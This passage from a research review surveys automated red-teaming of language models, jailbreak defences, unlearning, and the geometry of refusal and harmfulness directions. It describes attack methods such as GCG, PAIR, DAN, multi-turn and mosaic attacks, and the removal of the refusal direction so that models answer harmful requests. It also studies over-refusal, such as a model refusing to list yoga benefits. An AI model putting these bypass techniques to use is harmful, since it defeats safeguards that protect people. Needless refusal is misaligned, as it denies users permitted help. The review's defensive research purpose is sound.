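Researchers can also train an attacker model to find new attacks instead of choosing the styles by hand. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a classifier rates how harmful the answer is. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that get answers rated as more harmful. This is one way to automate red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

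An attacker model often finds one prompt that works and repeats it. In an extreme case from *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, succeeded 98% of the time against Gemma 2B but produced almost identical prompts. Those prompts never worked on nine of ten other chat models.

The paper's alternative uses a GFlowNet, a training method that aims to sample many good solutions rather than find the single best one. It trains the attacker to produce each prompt x with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(R(x)/β), where R(x) is the prompt's expected harm score and p(x) is how likely an ordinary language model is to write it. A smaller β concentrates the attacker on fewer, higher-scoring prompts. The researchers then collect the successful prompts and train a new attacker on all of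 them.

They then generated 1,024 prompts with each of six methods, fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2B to refuse each set, and tested every copy on prompts from all six methods. The copy trained on the diverse set resisted the other reinforcement learning attackers best, and none of the other copies could defend against the diverse attacker.

Here too, the more varied attacks were also stronger. One rival method, which rewards the attacker for novelty, found no prompts that worked on Gemma 2B. A model has little to learn from training on 1,024 failed attacks, however varied they are.

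Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Active Attacks* by periodically fine-tuning the target to refuse the prompts found so far and restarting the attacker from scratch. Similar prompts then no longer earned a reward, so the attacker had to find different ones. The default was five rounds, which added only about 6% to the training time.

They again used 1,024 prompts from each method to fine-tune four small chat models. On average, the models resisted 99.7% of attacks after training on prompts from Active Attacks, 91.0% after the GFlowNet prompts and 81.5% after the REINFORCE prompts. The gap between Active Attacks and GFlowNet was larger when each method attacked a model trained on the other's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, and GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time.

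The benefit carried over to much larger models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on prompts found by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it then resisted 99.3% of attacks. When fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts instead, it resisted 70.5%, no better than when fine-tuned on prompts that a language model wrote after seeing five examples.

This is strong evidence that variety helps, but mostly variety in what the prompts ask for. Yun and colleagues measured diversity by categories of harm, such as privacy and hate, and their sample prompts are short, undisguised questions. *TRIDENT* found a similar benefit when it varied the kinds of harm separately. Training on two of its 14 categories made the model safer overall, but less safe in the other 12 than training on all 14 did. A model can learn that more kinds of request are harmful without getting better at recognizing them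 when they are written as a screenplay or in a cipher.

The 99.7% could also include some over-refusal. One sample prompt is the question of whether it is wrong to dislike someone of another race. The attacker earned a reward because the target gave a bad answer, but the question has good answers, and the fine-tuning taught the model to refuse it. Yun and colleagues found no loss of ability on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they did not check whether the models still answered harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

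### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

Self-play trains the attacker and the defender at the same time. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. It disguises a plain request as the attacker, then answers the disguised version as the defender. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward when it refuses those, so the method produces its own benign contrast examples.

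The researchers offer a proof that the defender would answer every prompt safely if this game reached an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose a harmful answer has a negative score and a refusal scores 0. The defender tries to raise the score, and the attacker tries to lower it. The defender can always get 0 by refusing, so the equilibrium score can't be negative. If some prompt still produced a harmful answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the score below 0, so the players wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

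If this held in practice, it wouldn't matter whether the model had learned about harm or about styles, because the attacker would have tried every style. But the proof assumes an attacker that can find any prompt and a judge that never makes mistakes, and Liu and colleagues accept that training is unlikely to reach the equilibrium exactly. GPT-4o sorted the attacks by the 35 tactics that the WildJailbreak researchers had named by hand. The self-play attacker's attacks were as varied as if it had used about 4.6 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 for an attacker trained against a fixed defender and a possible maximum of 35.

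To measure the benefit of a changing attacker, the researchers also trained defenders against fixed sets of attacks. Some versions included ordinary helpful examples in the training, because without them the quality of the model's conversation fell sharply. These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B, a chat model that already had safety training:

| Additional training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | DAN attacks that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused |
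|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Fixed attacks, with helpful examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Self-play, with helpful examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.1% |

Self-play clearly beat fixed attacks on WildJailbreak, but the attacker rewrote requests from WildJailbreak's plain data, so this test is closer to the training than DAN is. On DAN, self-play had a large advantage without the helpful examples but none with them, and the version with them is the more usable model. Self-play also led to slightly more refusals of disguised harmless requests, though the rate stayed low.

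One variant casts doubt on whether attack variety caused the gains. Normally, the attacker and defender both write out private reasoning before they act. When the researchers removed this step, the attacks became less diverse than in any other version, but the Qwen model ended up about as robust. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on WildJailbreak and 8.2% on DAN. If variety were the main source of protection, this model should have been less robust.

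The most demanding tests used attacks that adjust to the model's answers. X-Teaming plans an attack over several messages. The self-play attacker had only written single prompts, so X-Teaming is close to a held-out family. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the smallest Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 76% to 66% on the largest. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt much as the self-play attacker does, lost between 39% and 51% of its success on the same models. The protection extended to the less familiar attack but was weaker there, as the attack-style view predicts. The researchers didn't report these tests for defenders trained on fixed attacks, so it is unknown how much of the protection came from self-play.

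*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) applies self-play to mosaic attacks, which spread a harmful goal over a sequence of messages. Training reduced the success rate of held-out mosaic attacks from 17.0% to 7.7% against a Qwen model and from 63.0% to 48.5% against a Gemma model. Attack success against the Qwen model also fell by 68.3% on AdvBench requests and 52.6% on WildJailbreak requests, both outside its training distribution. AdvBench differs from the training data mainly in what it asks for, so its larger reduction may again reflect transfer to new requests more than to new disguises.

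Over-refusal can distort all of these comparisons, and it varies widely between models. When Liu and colleagues ran self-play without private reasoning on Llama 3.1 8B, the model answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method. On Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 94.8% and 96.9%. They also tested LLM-LAT, a defence that had almost eliminated harmful answers on the same Llama model, and found that the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered fell from 92.4% before training to 0.4% after.

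## Can a model resist disguised requests after training only on plain ones?

If a model can learn to recognize harm only by training on varied disguises, then training without any should leave it weak against them. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse plain requests like the one about the stop sign, and the chatbot then also refuses the film scene and the Base64 version. It can't have learned to refuse those styles from examples in this training, which had none. On the prior-recognition view, the model could already tell what those prompts asked for, and the training only made it act on that. But the chatbot would also refuse them if it had become more cautious about everything, or if its original safety training had already included many jailbreaks.

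### Adjusting a model without changing its weights

The defence in *AttentionSwitch* is a useful test of this inference because it can change very little about the model. Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which gather information from the text so far. At each token of the prompt, a head computes a list of numbers, called a query, that determines which tokens the head draws on. It combines information from those tokens into another list, its output, which it passes to the rest of the model.

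The defence leaves all of the model's own weights frozen and multiplies the outputs of selected heads by a factor α:

α = exp[λ · tanh(q·w/√d + b)]

Here q is the head's query after normalization, d is the length of the query, and w and b are learned separately for each head. The researchers set λ to log 5, so α stays between 1/5 and 5. Every number in the head's output is multiplied by α, which changes the strength of the head's contribution but not its direction. Since α depends on the query, it can strengthen a head for one prompt and weaken the same head for another.

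In the first of three training stages, the researchers learn w and b for every head. They then give each head a score and train the scores together with w and b, adding random noise to the scores to try different sets of heads. Finally, they keep the top 20% of heads and continue to adjust w and b for those alone. The training target is the model's original answer for harmless prompts and, for harmful ones, a refusal modelled on those the model already gives. The finished defence has on the order of 10,000 learned numbers, in a model with billions, and it acts only while the model processes the prompt.

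Each w tests for a property of the query, much like a probe, but its result also changes what the model does. The defence has so few learned numbers and examples that it probably relies on distinctions the frozen model already makes.

### Fifteen plain requests

The main version of the defence was trained on 30 prompts. Half were harmless, and the other half were five plain harmful requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG attacks. Three other versions each used 15 harmful prompts of just one of these kinds. The researchers tested the defence on five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using 2,115 new harmful prompts. These covered the three kinds from training, five other attacks that optimize a string of tokens, and PAIR.

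They also measured how often the models answered ordinary instructions, and how often they refused harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football. Averaged over the five models, the results were as follows:

| Defence and its harmful training prompts | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary instructions answered | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
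| No defence | 71.21% | 99.08% | 8.64% |
| Head scaling, plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Head scaling, human-written attacks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| Head scaling, GCG attacks only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| Head scaling, all three kinds | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all three kinds | 96.14% | 24.64% | 81.60% |

On average, training on plain requests alone worked almost exactly as well as training on all three kinds, with similar over-refusal. Plain requests did slightly better on DeepSeek and OpenChat, while the mix did better on Llama 3.1, Vicuna and Gemma 3. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that variety among attacks teaches a model to recognize harm.

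Training on disguised examples helped a little. After training on human-written attacks only, 1.7% of harmful prompts got through, compared with 3.6% after training on plain requests. But the human-written training set had no variety of attack families either. Human-written attacks were the most successful of the three kinds of training prompt against the undefended models, so the advantage may come from harder examples.

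That version's training data has the same gaps as the 200-request example. With the defence, OpenChat rejected 99.1% of plain harmful requests, up from 68.5% without it, so it did not learn to refuse only disguised requests. It could still have learned to refuse anything that was either harmful or disguised, since the test included no harmless requests in an attack style.

The fine-tuned models rejected nearly as many attacks, but mostly because they had stopped being useful. Four of the five answered fewer than 14% of ordinary instructions, and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to about the level of random guessing. Only Gemma 3 stayed usable. All five models were trained on all three kinds of prompt, so the results don't show what fine-tuning on plain requests alone would have done.

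### Caution, weak attacks and earlier safety training

A general rise in caution can't easily explain the head-scaling results. After training on plain requests, refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose by less than two percentage points, while rejections of harmful prompts rose by 25. Another experiment in the paper replaced the factors that depend on the prompt with ones that are the same for every prompt. With the mixed training set, this lowered the rejection rate from 96.58% to 82.87% and slightly raised over-refusal. Much of the protection therefore came from responding differently to different prompts. The models could still have become more likely to reject odd-looking prompts in particular.

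Many of the test attacks were weak, however. Before the defence, Llama 3.1 refused 94.5% of plain harmful requests and 97.5% of requests containing a string from UAT, a 2019 attack, so UAT didn't work on it at all. Six of the nine kinds of test prompt used such optimized strings, and a seventh had no disguise. Only the human-written attacks and PAIR reworded the request in ordinary language, as a film scene does.

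The human-written and PAIR attacks were also the strongest, and plain training still worked well against them. On average, the undefended models rejected 57.2% of the human-written attacks and 48.9% of the PAIR attacks. After training on 15 plain requests, they rejected 94.4% and 93.8%. Weak attacks inflate the overall average, but they don't explain these gains.

The main test was not adaptive. The undefended models have identical scores for GCG and PAIR in the main test and in a separate adaptive one, which suggests that the main test used prompts developed against the undefended models. In the adaptive test, GCG and PAIR adjusted their prompts to the defended models, which rejected 85.23% of the attacks on average, compared with about 59% for the undefended models. The paper describes the harmful training prompts for this test as plain, so the test seems to have used the plain-only version.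 If so, attacks succeeded nearly three times as often as the non-adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR had. On Llama 3.1, the defended model rejected 78.3% of adaptive PAIR attacks, not much more than the undefended model's 71.5%.

Earlier safety training is harder to rule out. All five were chat models that already refused many harmful requests, and three of them rejected more than three quarters of the test prompts before the defence was applied. Their developers may have trained them on jailbreaks. If so, the models could have learned to recognize disguised harm from diverse adversarial training, and the 15 plain requests may only have reactivated that ability.

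OpenChat is the most informative model here because it had the weakest refusals. It rejected only 48.9% of human-written attacks without the defence and 85.1% after training on plain requests. The model could clearly distinguish many of those attacks from harmless prompts before this training. The experiment can't establish whether that ability came from pretraining or from earlier safety training, and the prior-recognition view is correct only if it came mostly from pretraining.

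### Unlearning harmful answers

An earlier study, *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), also got strong resistance to jailbreaks by training on plain requests, but it used a different method. The researchers split 200 HarmBench requests evenly between training and testing. No training prompt contained a jailbreak. Each harmful training request came with both a harmful answer and a refusal, and the researchers added 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve the models' general abilities.

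Some of their methods use unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular content. Their own version, Safe Unlearning, includes this loss for a request x and its harmful answer y:

−log σ(−β · log[P(y|x)/P₀(y|x)])

P is the probability that the model being trained gives to the harmful answer, P₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely than it was originally. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

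Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same requests. Their baseline models trained only on the harmless conversations. Attack success rates on the 100 unseen requests were as follows:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: baseline | Llama: refusal training | Llama: Safe Unlearning | Mistral 7B: baseline | Mistral: refusal training | Mistral: Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
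| None | 25% | 17% | 0% | 67% | 34% | 1% |
| Human-written | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% | 74.2% | 27.3% | 1.7% |
| AutoDAN | 91% | 78% | 1% | 94% | 77% | 4% |
| GCG | 73% | 68% | 4% | 87% | 84% | 5% |
| PAIR | 80% | 69% | 15% | 73% | 65% | 26% |
| Harmful opening | 87% | 88% | 0% | 92% | 85% | 0% |

AutoDAN, like GCG and PAIR, refines its prompts repeatedly, and the last attack makes the model start its reply with the first words of a harmful answer. Safe Unlearning was far more effective than refusal training against all of these attacks. More surprisingly, it also protected against requests on harmful subjects absent from the training set, which Zhang and colleagues call a ripple effect.

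The researchers explain this by noting that disguises change the request much more than the answer, as in the stop-sign example. When they plotted the models' internal activations, plain harmful requests formed one cluster and jailbreak versions formed others, but harmful answers clustered together across subjects. Training a model to be less likely to produce some harmful answers should therefore also make it less likely to produce others with similar activations.

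Harmful answers also share steps, such as using a false ID, and stock openings, such as "Here are". After unlearning, the probability that Llama would begin its answer to an unseen request about sabotaging a laboratory with such an opening fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion. Llama remained likely to use one when answering a harmless question about business etiquette in Japan, where the probability barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928.

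The clusters are weaker evidence than these probabilities. The harmless answers in the plots were answers to different, harmless questions, so some of the separation could come from subject matter. Jailbreaks moved the requests into new clusters, but a two-dimensional plot can't show whether the activations still contained a signal of harm.

Over-refusal accounts for part of the protection on Llama. After Safe Unlearning, Llama refused 29.6% of harmless XSTest questions, up from 4.0%. But circuit breakers, another method in the comparison, cut the success rate of human-written attacks on Llama to 3.9% while raising over-refusal only to 5.2%. This method trains a model so that its activations on harmful answers point in a different direction than before, and models defended this way sometimes produce nonsense instead of a refusal.

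That possibility makes the study less relevant to whether models recognize disguised requests. A model could resist a coded prompt without understanding the request, by beginning to answer and breaking down only when the answer turns harmful.

### Later tests of unlearning

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested a similar idea by setting weights to zero. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, then removed the ones that contributed most, except those that ordinary tasks also relied on. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks.

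To see whether this spread between subjects, the researchers chose weights using one type of harm, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech. They left out any example that involved both. Harmful answers fell substantially in almost every pairing, which supports the claim that harmful answers on different subjects rely on some of the same mechanisms. This tests the main part of the explanation, though it does not repeat the unlearning experiment.

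Zhang and colleagues' claim that unlearning removes harmful knowledge has less support. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their altered models on harmful examples, the harmful answers largely returned, so much of the knowledge must have survived. The models could also still detect and explain harm. As a side effect, they refused harmless requests more often, including some for financial advice. But harmful answers stayed rare even when the researchers disabled refusal, so caution doesn't fully explain why they were rare.

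These weights were much easier to separate from ordinary abilities in chat models than in base models. In OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from different stages of training, the separation mostly appeared after training on preferences between good and bad responses. Any ripple effect may also depend on earlier safety training.

Stronger attacks have also exposed weaknesses in methods of this kind:

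- Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced attackers up to 30 minutes per attempt against four defences that were not trained against particular attacks, including circuit breakers. On the three open models, people succeeded on 20 to 65 percentage points more of the requests than six automated attacks combined. More than 90% of the successful attempts needed several messages.
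- *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) raised attack success against two circuit-breaker models from under 16% to 100% by changing the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals, so it is not a realistic attack on a closed chatbot.
- *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) tested negative preference optimization, the method that Safe Unlearning extends. It lost much of its effect when an improved version of GCG attacked the model, although smoothing the model's weights during training prevented this.

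None of these three tested Safe Unlearning, but they suggest that the low success rates of automated attacks against it overstate how well it would withstand a determined person.

### Where training on plain requests failed

The refusal-training results in the table make it harder to conclude that models already recognize disguised harmful requests and need only plain examples to learn to refuse them. The same 100 requests gave Llama very little protection when the training target was only a refusal. In the WildJailbreak experiment, a model trained on plain data still answered more than half of the disguised harmful requests. Han and colleagues address this gap by using a model's refusal of a plain request as the training target for the disguised version of the same request.

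Ordinary fine-tuning on plain requests can give a model some resistance to disguised ones. It gave partial protection against persona disguises in *TRIDENT*, and training on 15 plain requests gave stronger protection against the attacks in *AttentionSwitch*.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Before any defence was applied, GCG succeeded about 9% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B in *AttentionSwitch*, compared with 73% on the baseline version of the same model in Zhang and colleagues' unlearning study. The attacks in the unlearning study were probably much stronger. The two studies also used different judges, and the unlearning study's baseline had undergone extra fine-tuning that may have weakened its refusals.

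The training method may also matter. Ordinary fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so a model has many ways to fit 100 plain requests, including rules about their wording that no disguised request would trigger. Head scaling can only strengthen or weaken what the model already computes. If one of those computations tracks harm across disguises, a few plain examples may be enough to find it. This difference would explain why training on plain requests can fail in a model that recognizes disguised harm, so such a failure doesn't refute the prior-recognition view.

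A more decisive experiment would apply head scaling to a model whose developers had trained it to refuse only plain harmful requests. If head scaling with 15 more plain requests made the model resist harmful requests disguised as film scenes or written in cipher, while it still answered harmless requests, earlier training on jailbreaks could not explain the resistance.

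## Do language models represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

Head scaling worked with 15 plain requests, probably because the frozen models already computed something that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. That signal could be a judgment about harm or an early stage of the decision to refuse. The two are hard to tell apart in a model that refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Researchers have tried to separate them by finding directions in a model's activations and changing the activations along those directions.

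### Finding a direction and changing it

The simplest way to find a direction is called difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers per token instead of several thousand. Two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1.

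The strength of an activation x along this direction is x·r̂. The harmful average has a strength of 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8. A new prompt with the activation (5, 5) has a strength of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is closer to the harmful average.

Researchers can then change the activations in two ways:

- **Adding the direction** replaces x with x + r. This moves the harmless average from (2, 2) to (5, 6), where the harmful average was.
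- **Removing the direction** replaces x with x − (x·r̂)r̂. For the new prompt, this gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a strength of 0 along r̂.

After removal, every prompt has the same strength along r̂, so the model can't use that direction to tell prompts apart. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction affects what the model does, which a probe alone can't establish.

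### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones to calculate a direction at every layer for each token between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They then kept the direction that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

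The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer sharply reduced refusals and led the models to give harmful answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

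These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but not that it represents harm. The models refused almost all of the harmful requests used to find it and answered almost all of the harmless ones, so the same subtraction would pick up either property. The yoga reply doesn't settle the question either, because the model may have come to treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have been unable to avoid refusing and made up a plausible excuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that people can easily name. Some later work still treats harmfulness and refusal as equivalent. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), for instance, scores a prompt's harmfulness by its strength along the refusal direction.

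Researchers can separate harmfulness from refusal only by using cases where one occurs without the other, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined such cases in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat models receive each request inside a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The researchers compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker before the reply. The model has processed the whole request at both points.

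When the researchers left out the markers after the request, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2, and from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form only as the model processes these markers.

At each of the two tokens, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then compared the model's mistakes with both averages, using the score

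s = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(answered harmless)),

where h is the activation for the request and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. On average, the mistakes fell as follows:

| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last marker before the reply |
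|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations grouped requests mainly by harmfulness at the end of the request, and mainly by the model's decision just before the reply. All three models showed this pattern, although in Llama 2 the grouping by decision appeared only in the later layers. The researchers also checked nearby tokens, but only the last token of the request grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model. *HARC* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers in five model families.

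The reversal is good evidence that the representation at the end of the request contains more than an early version of the decision to refuse. It is weaker evidence that the representation contains a judgment about harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. For example, all of the wrongly refused requests and some of the correctly answered ones came from XSTest, so they could have clustered together because of their similar style.

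### Asking the model about harm

The researchers defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. On Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Yet adding either direction to the activations on harmless requests could make a model refuse. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

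Both directions can cause refusal, so the researchers needed a task in which increasing harmfulness should produce a different word than increasing refusal. In their reply-inversion test, they give the model a user's request and ask whether it could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct reply to a harmful request is therefore a word that normally begins a helpful answer, while "No" expresses refusal.

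For a harmless request, the two directions had these effects:

| Change to the activations | Reply to the request itself | Reply to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helpful answer | "No" |
| Add the harmfulness direction | Refusal, more often in some models than others | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Add the refusal direction | Refusal | Mostly stays "No" |

Likewise, on harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model reply "No", as if the request were harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

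The result for the harmfulness direction is hard to explain without some representation of harm. The direction can produce "Certainly" and can also cause the model to refuse an ordinary request, so it can't just be making refusal words more likely or making the model more agreeable.

The result for the refusal direction is less conclusive. If this direction makes "No" more likely whatever the question, it could hide a change in the model's judgment. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to every token because it otherwise had almost no effect. They also worded the question differently for each model, because the smaller models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. The test therefore shows that the two directions differ, but not that the refusal direction contains no information about harm.

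### Harm or alarming words?

A direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones might track alarming words or the typical phrasing of a test set. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen with probes. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training, but simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did almost as well. The probes often failed on harmful requests from other datasets, and one trained on Llama 3.1 70B detected only 0.5% of HarmBench requests.

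The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. Probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these requests as malicious. Most of the errors disappeared when GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing.

As in the 200-request example, the harmless training examples were all ordinary, so phrasing alone could separate them from the harmful ones. The probes' failure shows that a probe can rely on phrasing, but the model may still have a better representation of harm. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly warns that its own probes may have separated datasets by source or topic.

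Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones offer a fairer test. XSTest matches harmless questions with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. For example, it matches a question about killing a Python process, a computing task, with one about killing a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with these prompts and tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best classifier that saw only the text had an AUC of 0.728.

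The base models therefore represented information about harm beyond what was in the words alone. Tsatsos applied the same probes to the chat versions of these models without retraining the probes. The probes' AUC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 34 degrees. Chat training preserved much of the distinction in the base models, as the prior-recognition view predicts.

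The probes did worse on another benchmark, OR-Bench, where their AUC was between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. They also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. The benchmark's labels come from automated moderation and may contain errors, but these are unlikely to explain such a high rate.

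*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a clearer result for Falcon-Mamba, a model that processes text without attention. The AUC reached up to 0.99 on a version of XSTest whose harmful and harmless prompts were matched so closely that a classifier based on surface features scored 0.54.

Alarming words affect refusal even if the model also represents harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sorted prompts into four groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words. In a statistical model of the refusals, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 and alarming wording by about 9. Refusal depended much more on harm than on wording, though the harmful and harmless prompts again came from different datasets.

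### One refusal direction or several?

If harm and refusal are separate, refusal itself could still involve more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. Adding a direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones without changing its other answers.

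They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where the b's are at right angles to one another. In two dimensions, the cone contains b₁, b₂ and every direction between them. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, though directions sampled from the larger cones were often less effective. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

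Directions at right angles do not necessarily control separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, another at right angles to it also weakened in later layers. They therefore searched for pairs of directions where removing either one did not change the strength of the other at any layer. They found several such directions, and removing more of them at once from Gemma 2 2B made it answer more harmful requests. Removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the usual difference-in-means direction.

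This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that one direction contains the entire refusal mechanism. However, every search used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated with the usual refusal direction. They acknowledge that the resulting directions may therefore be less distinct than they seem.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, from declining to help with a crime to saying that a question is incomplete. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for most pairs of these kinds had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Adding any of the directions to the model's activations had almost the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused.

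Removing directions revealed more of a difference. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction can therefore control most safety refusals without being the only source of refusal. Removing it may also leave some refusals of harmful requests in place. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the basic removal experiment and found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

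Some of the refusal directions in a concept cone could represent reasons to refuse, including harm, while others control the refusal itself. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse almost as often as adding the refusal direction did, so an optimized search for directions that control refusal might well find the harmfulness direction too. A reply-inversion test on each direction could help tell the two kinds apart.

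### Does refusal depend on the harm signal?

A model can represent harm without acting on it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, after which the models also answered new harmful requests. But the activations at the last token of those requests remained almost as close to the harmful group as before, so the fine-tuning had barely changed whether the models represented the requests as harmful.

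The fine-tuning did not erase the refusal signal either. The researchers calculated a new direction from harmful requests that the models now answered, and adding it to harmless requests still caused refusals. A model that complies may therefore still contain a direction that can control refusal.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested more directly which information affects refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found three directions in OLMo 3 7B that track moral content in stories, fables and ethical scenarios, then copied the activations along one or more of them from one request to the other in each of 42 matched pairs.

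Copying more of this moral content increasingly affected the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at about that of a single harm direction. About three quarters of the information that affected refusal lay outside the three moral directions. OLMo's refusals thus depended partly on harm but little on the broader moral information available to the model.

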